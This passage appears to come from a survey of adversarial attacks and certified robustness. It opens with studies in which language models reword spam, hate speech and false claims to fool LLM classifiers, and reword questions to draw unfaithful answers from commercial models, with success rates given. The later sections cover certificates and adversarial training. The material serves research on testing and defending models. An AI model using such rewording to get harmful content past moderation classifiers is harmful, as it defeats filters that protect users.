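Large language models can rewrite whole sentences, so recent work no longer depends on lists of substitute words. Researchers also use these models to check whether the rewritten text keeps its meaning. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to reword spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and false political statements. They attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which classified the texts from a written instruction without further training. Neither is among the leading models of 2026. The table gives the main attack's success rates on texts that the target model had classified correctly before they were reworded.

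| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam messages | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 100% |

In an earlier attack, a language model followed fixed instructions to make small edits such as typos and synonyms. This attack fooled the two models on at most 1.2% of texts in each of these tests, much less often than guided rewriting did.

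It is unknown how many of the successes are valid, because a language model, Llama-3-70B, judged similarity and there was no human study. Sultana and colleagues read some of the rewritten texts and found that hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive, spam had lost its links and phone numbers, and some false statements had become fictional scenarios. Llama-3-70B gave high similarity scores even to texts that kept only fragments of the original. A classifier is right to let through a post that is no longer hateful, so the 96.8% for hate speech may include many correct answers.

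In the main tests, the same model acted as classifier and judge. In each successful attack, it judged two texts to be similar in meaning but gave them different labels. If texts that similar must have the same true label, the model made a mistake either in classifying them or in judging their similarity. Only an independent check, such as one by a human reader, can show which.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a stricter test of meaning for a different task. The model under attack answers a question from a passage, and the attacker may reword only the question. The attack accepts a new question only if a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, classifies the new and original questions as following from each other. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also checks whether the answers are faithful to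 the passage.

The tests covered five commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-chat. On the dataset ANAH-v2, the attack that generally worked best turned between 10% and 40% of the faithful answers into unfaithful ones. On FaithEval, the range was 46.7% to 70.3%. FaithEval's passages are deliberately false, so a model that answers from its own correct knowledge counts as unfaithful. In tests on smaller open models, replacing words with synonyms succeeded at most 10.7% of the time, while rewording the whole question reached 60.7%.

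Sharma and colleagues also had two people check the judge on 150 randomly chosen examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two people's agreement with the judge was 0.80 and 0.86 on faithfulness, and 0.68 and 0.64 on sameness of meaning. The judge is useful by this measure, but it is less reliable on sameness of meaning, which determines which texts belong in the neighbourhood.

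An occasional mistake by the judge matters more in an attack than in an ordinary survey because the attacker can keep trying. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of invalid rewrites and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who submits 100 invalid rewrites has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. The judge could therefore appear 99% reliable on invalid texts in a random sample of its decisions, even if many of the attack's reported successes were invalid. People would have to check those successes to find out.

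## Proofs and training that cover a whole neighbourhood

A certificate must cover every neighbour, including those not tried in any attack. Computing one is hard for most neural networks but takes only a little arithmetic for a linear classifier, whether the input is an image, a table row or a text.

### One linear classifier, three neighbourhoods

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results:

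$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

It returns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose that the positive answer is correct and the score is 1.0. This is the margin, the amount that an attacker has to take off the score. The classifier is robust over $N(x)$ if no neighbour loses that much:

$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} \left(s(x) - s(x')\right) < s(x).$$

The numbers in the three examples below are invented.

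**Image.** Take a picture of four pixels with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$. The attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raises the others by $\epsilon$, so the largest loss is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 8\epsilon.$$

Clipping can only make the loss smaller.

**Table.** Suppose the classifier detects fraudulent loan applications. Raising the years with the current employer from 0 to 5 takes 0.5 off the score, and changing the job type from "employed" to "self-employed" takes off 0.6. Let $c_j(v)$ be the loss when feature $j$ takes the value $v$. The largest loss is

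$$\max_{x' \models \Omega} \sum_j c_j(x'_j),$$

where $\Omega$ is again the set of conditions on a possible record. The two edits together cost 1.1, which changes the answer. But if self-employed applicants must enter 0 years with an employer, no valid application contains both edits.

**Text.** Here the classifier adds up one weight per word. $c_i$ is the largest loss that any permitted substitute for word $i$ can cause. If the attacker may replace at most $R$ words, the largest total loss is the sum of the $R$ largest $c_i$. In this text, three words have substitutes, and their largest losses are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2.

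| Neighbourhood | Largest loss | Lowest score | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, budget 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Image, budget 0.15 | 1.2 | −0.2 | No |
| Table, edits combine freely | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | −0.1 | No |
| Table, the relation forbids the pair | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Text, one swap | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Text, all three swaps | 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.3 | −0.3 | No |

These answers are exact because each change has the same effect whatever else the attacker does. In a neural network, the effect of one change depends on the others, so the losses can't just be added together. Most certificates therefore calculate an upper bound on the loss, which may be higher than the loss an attacker can actually cause.

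### Interval bounds for pixels

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values that each number in a network can take. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, applied it to $\ell_\infty$ balls. Each pixel starts with an interval whose centre $\mu$ is its original value and whose radius $r$ is $\epsilon$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ then produces intervals with

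$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A unit with the four weights above and an original value of 1.0 has a radius of 0.8 at a budget of 0.1, so its value lies between 0.2 and 1.8. If the network then applies a function that never decreases, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval.

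The next layer starts from these intervals. At the last layer, each label's score has an interval, and the certificate holds if the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network.

This method treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently, so the ranges it computes can be too wide. Suppose two units both copy a pixel that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an ordinarily trained network even where the network is robust.

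Gowal and colleagues therefore trained networks to have tight bounds. They added a term to the usual loss, calculated from the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others. They started with a budget of zero and raised it slowly, because training was unstable otherwise. The table shows their verified error rates converted to certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the ball.

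| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.77% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.04% |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | 6.13% |

At the same CIFAR-10 budget, AutoAttack leaves the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.04%, though that is an upper estimate.

### Boxes around words

A word has no interval of its own, so Jia and colleagues made one from the vectors of the words in its candidate set. For each coordinate $j$ of the vector at position $i$, the interval runs from the smallest value among the permitted words to the largest:

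$$\left[\min_{v \in S(x,i)} \phi(v)_j,\ \max_{v \in S(x,i)} \phi(v)_j\right],$$

where $\phi(v)$ is the vector of word $v$. Together, the intervals form a box that contains every permitted word. From there, the method is the same as for pixels.

The box also contains points that don't correspond to any word. Suppose "good" has the vector (0.9, 0.3), its only substitute "fine" has (0.4, 0.8), and the model adds the two coordinates. Both words score 1.2, so the swap has no effect. But the box has a corner at (0.4, 0.3), which scores 0.7. The certificate has to allow for a 0.5 drop in score that no attacker can cause, so it fails if the margin is 0.4. The extra points never make a certificate false, but they can prevent one even where the model is robust.

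Jia and colleagues reduced this waste by adding a layer that moves the word vectors before the method draws the boxes. During training, the layer learned to place the vectors so that they fit into tighter boxes. Without it, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on IMDB development data.

In their tests, the attacker could replace any number of words. Each replacement had to be one of up to eight neighbours of the original word in a counter-fitted vector space, and had to pass a language-model check.

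| Model and training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network, ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional network, random swaps added to the training data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional network, interval training | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors, interval training | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the network trained with interval bounds on IMDB, true robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0% on the 1,000 reviews tested. For the network trained on random swaps, it could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Interval training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. Computing the certificates for the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

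A box suits an attacker who may replace every word. If the attacker may change only a few, a box around all the options also includes sentences in which every word has changed. For this case, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used a simplex, a shape whose corners are the original sentence and one point for each possible single swap. If up to $\delta$ swaps are allowed, each swap's point lies in the same direction from the original as the swapped sentence, but $\delta$ times as far away. A sentence with $\delta$ swaps is the average of the $\delta$ matching corners, so it lies inside the simplex.

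The simplex can give a looser bound than the box. In the linear text example with two swaps allowed, the true worst loss is 1.1. The box gives 1.3, and the simplex gives 1.4, which is twice the largest single loss. The simplex is tighter for longer sentences, where the box adds up the losses from every word.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues also tried every permitted change, so they could measure robust accuracy exactly. Each typo replaced a character with one next to it on the keyboard, and the synonyms came from a database of paraphrases.

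| Training | SST film sentences, up to 3 typos | SST film sentences, up to 3 synonyms | AG News, up to 2 typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 69.8% | 65.1% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 25.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Interval bounds | 73.1% | 76.5% | 87.1% |

Some sentences had more than 1.4 million versions with up to three typos. The adversarially trained network seemed to be 74.9% accurate on these typos when tested with the HotFlip attack, but its true robust accuracy was 25.8%.

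All these networks are shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Random noise and overlapping samples

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, run an ordinary classifier on each and return the most common label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, which is called the smoothed classifier.

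If an attacker shifts the picture by $\delta$, all the noisy copies shift by $\delta$ too. When $\delta$ is small compared with the noise, the old and new copies come from nearly the same distribution, so the label frequencies can't change much. Let $p_A$ be the frequency of the most common label, $p_B$ that of the runner-up and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ length below

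$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and frequencies of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. Cohen and colleagues proved that these frequencies alone cannot justify a larger radius. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, which is $1.0/\sqrt{18} \approx 0.24$ for the four-pixel example.

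On full-size ImageNet pictures, they got these results:

| $\ell_2$ budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of four grey levels in every channel value of such a picture has an $\ell_2$ length of 6.1, about twice the largest budget in the table. Smoothing also has to run the model many times for each picture, and because it estimates the frequencies from samples, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

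Gaussian noise doesn't work on words, so *SAFER* replaces every word with a random one from a set of up to 100 related words. Suppose an attacker changes "good" to "great", and 90% of the words in the two sets are the same. The random replacement then has the same distribution in 90% of cases, so no label's frequency can change by more than 10 percentage points. For several swaps, the shares multiply. If $q_i$ is the smallest overlap between the set for word $i$ and the set for any of its synonyms, the frequency of a label changes by at most

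$$q = 1 - \prod_i q_i,$$

where the product covers the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. The certificate holds if the most common label leads the runner-up by more than $2q$. With two swaps and overlaps of 0.95 and 0.9, $q$ is 0.145, so the lead must exceed 29 points.

In a review of hundreds of words, this product would approach zero if every overlap were below 1. The method works because many overlaps are exactly 1. *SAFER* builds each set from synonyms, synonyms of synonyms and so on, and all the words in a group of fewer than 100 share the same set. This is close to the simple defence of treating neighbouring words as one, which had put "good" and "terrible" in the same group. The 100-word limit reduces that problem, though *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* argues that the random replacements still connect many unrelated words and lower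 clean accuracy.

*SAFER* certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews with a convolutional network and 87.35% with BERT, when the attacker could replace every word with any synonym that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In the same neighbourhood, the interval method of Jia and colleagues reached 79.74%, compared with 74.2% in Jia and colleagues' own tests. The causal-intervention paper reports 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. It describes these results as better than those of earlier methods, but its IMDB figure is well below both of *SAFER*'s, so the two papers can't have used the same test. Certified accuracies for text are comparable only if the allowed substitutions are the same.

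### Certificates for insertions and deletions

A certificate that covers only word substitutions does not cover a text with even one inserted word. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a form of smoothing that also covers insertions and deletions, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text classifiers with more than two labels. The method deletes each word with probability $p$, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times.

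The noise consists only of deletions, but the proof covers insertions and substitutions too. If an attacker has inserted one word, the noise deletes that word with probability $p$, and what remains has the same distribution as the noisy original. Let $\mu_1$ be a lower limit on the frequency of the most common label and $\mu_2$ an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The certificate covers

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

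edits of any kind. With a deletion rate of 90% and frequencies of 95% and 5%, this gives five edits. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the formula gives only six, so a larger radius requires a higher deletion rate.

| Dataset | Average length | Deletion rate | Median radius | Clean accuracy, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 words | 80% | 2 edits | 94.84% → 93.33% |
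| IMDB | 231 words | 90% | 2 edits | 93.47% → 88.26% |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 words | 90% | 6 edits | 98.02% → 97.81% |
| SatNews, satirical and real news | 385 words | 95% | 8 edits | 94.22% → 92.07% |

For spam, the median radius is the largest that a 90% deletion rate allows, so the classifier can evidently recognise most of these emails from a random tenth of their words.

*AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually spare more. This raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average across four datasets. In the best case, the median number of texts that a certificate covers rose by a factor of $10^{30}$.

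*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) calculates, without random sampling, the most that one character edit can change the margin between two labels' scores. It then divides the model's margin by that limit. With a margin of 1.0 and a limit of 0.4 per edit, up to two edits cannot change the predicted label. The method applies to convolutional networks, and *AdaptDel* describes the method's guarantees as much smaller than those from smoothing.

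Other recent work still uses word substitutions. *S-GBT* (2026) aims to certify every combination of synonyms, defining a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in a vector space. This is essentially the neighbourhood that Jia and colleagues used in 2019. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, choosing substitutes using WordNet and vector similarity. It first filters the text down to its main content, then computes the certified radius for the filtered version.

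### Exact checks for tree ensembles

Many of the best classifiers for tables, such as XGBoost, add up the outputs of decision trees. Each tree compares features with thresholds, such as whether income is above $50,000, and outputs a number. The output is constant between thresholds, so gradients are useless. But the thresholds divide the neighbourhood into a finite number of cells, each with a single score, so checking every cell shows whether the model is robust in that neighbourhood.

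In an invented example, three decision trees detect fraudulent applications, and a positive combined score indicates fraud. The applicant earns $42,000 and has seven open accounts. The attacker can raise the income above $50,000 and reduce the open accounts to fewer than five.

| Cell | Tree 1 (income) | Tree 2 (accounts) | Tree 3 (income) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
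| Fewer accounts | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Higher income | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Both | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Every total is positive, so the detector is robust. Adding the lowest output of each tree would give −0.3 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.3, which would not certify the detector as robust. But no application can produce all three outputs, because the tree output of −0.3 requires an income above $50,000 and the output of 0.1 requires an income below it.

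A table with 20 features and ten thresholds for each has $11^{20}$ cells, too many to list. An evaluator can instead write the problem as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers, and have a solver find the lowest total. Rules such as "open accounts may not exceed total accounts" become extra conditions. If the solver finishes, it returns either a valid record that the model gets wrong or a proof that the neighbourhood contains none. The solver's running time can rise steeply with the size of the model. Gowal and colleagues, who used the same kind of solver to verify their image networks, stopped it after ten minutes per picture.

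### A proof about the wrong neighbourhood

A certificate covers every input in the neighbourhood as defined, including any whose true label has changed. For example, the certified MNIST model kept its original answers on altered digits that people read as different ones. Such cases are easy to find when edit distance defines the neighbourhood, because inserting one "not" can reverse a text's true label. If a certificate guarantees the same answer for both versions, the model must be wrong on one of them.

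This matters less in a long review, where one "not" rarely reverses the verdict. Still, Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that the importance of single words such as "not" may explain why smoothing lowered accuracy most on IMDB. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning. The same problem arises with tabular data, where a real rise in income can change whether an applicant would repay.

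A neighbourhood can also be too small. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out that nearly all certified defences for text at that time assumed the defender knew the attacker's synonym list. An attacker with a different list can choose a word the proof doesn't cover.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for model parameters that make the worst-case loss as small as possible:

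$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} J(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

The inner maximum requires searching for the most damaging neighbour of each training example, and the model then learns from that neighbour. The search must be repeated because the worst neighbour changes as the model does. An attack may miss the worst neighbour and so underestimate the maximum, whereas interval training uses a bound that overestimates it.

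Searching for a damaging picture takes fairly little computation, because a few steps of PGD usually find one. Even so, adversarial training takes roughly eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. For words, a gradient only indicates which swaps might work, and the attacker has to test combinations of them on the model. Jia and colleagues considered this too slow for every training step. HotFlip searches faster, but it left the typo model in the earlier table with many errors that only an exhaustive check revealed.

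Searching a norm ball around the word vectors takes less computation. Most points in the ball match no word, but they can still teach the model to give the same answer on nearby words. Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on AG News with a version of TextFooler that could change at most 30% of the words. Ordinary BERT was 19.1% accurate under the attack. Training with PGD around the word vectors raised this to 24.8%, and adding adversarial texts to the training data raised it to 38.6%. FreeLB++, a method with a larger search region, beat the best earlier defence by 13.6 points and slightly improved clean accuracy.

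### Training on changes that could not occur

If training examples can be useful without being possible inputs, training on examples from fast image-style attacks might protect models of other kinds of data. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this on text, network traffic and malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. The realistic attacks in their study took 3.8 to 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones. The table shows accuracy under a realistic attack after three kinds of training.

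| Task and realistic attack | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For text, the unrealistic examples came from DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, such as changing "poorly" to "pKorly". Training on them helped a little, but much less than training on TextFooler's synonyms. The difference remained after 20 passes through the data instead of five. Training on the synonyms also protected the model against PWWS, another synonym attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler as realistic because it replaces words with synonyms, but human readers have rejected many of its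 changes. This part of the study therefore compares misspellings with word swaps that are only sometimes valid.

**Botnet traffic.** Every example PGD produced broke the rules for valid traffic, yet training on these examples worked as well as training on valid records from FENCE. Both attacks changed the records in nearly the same direction, and both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. A model that had learned to resist PGD's change to this feature could resist FENCE's too. The 100% figures come from tests against one attack, and a stronger one might still succeed.

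**Malware.** AIMED edits real Windows programs and checks that they still run. Training on PGD's output made almost no difference, and neither did training on examples from MOEVA, the genetic search that also forms part of CAA, even when they satisfied written constraints. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 did not help. The unrealistic attacks moved the files in a different direction from AIMED and much less far. On average, AIMED's changes were about 42 times the distance from the malware to the nearest harmless file that the model recognised, while PGD's were 0.02 times that distance. The target was a random forest, which has no gradients, so PGD had attacked a neural network trained on the same data instead. That may be another reason why its examples helped so little.
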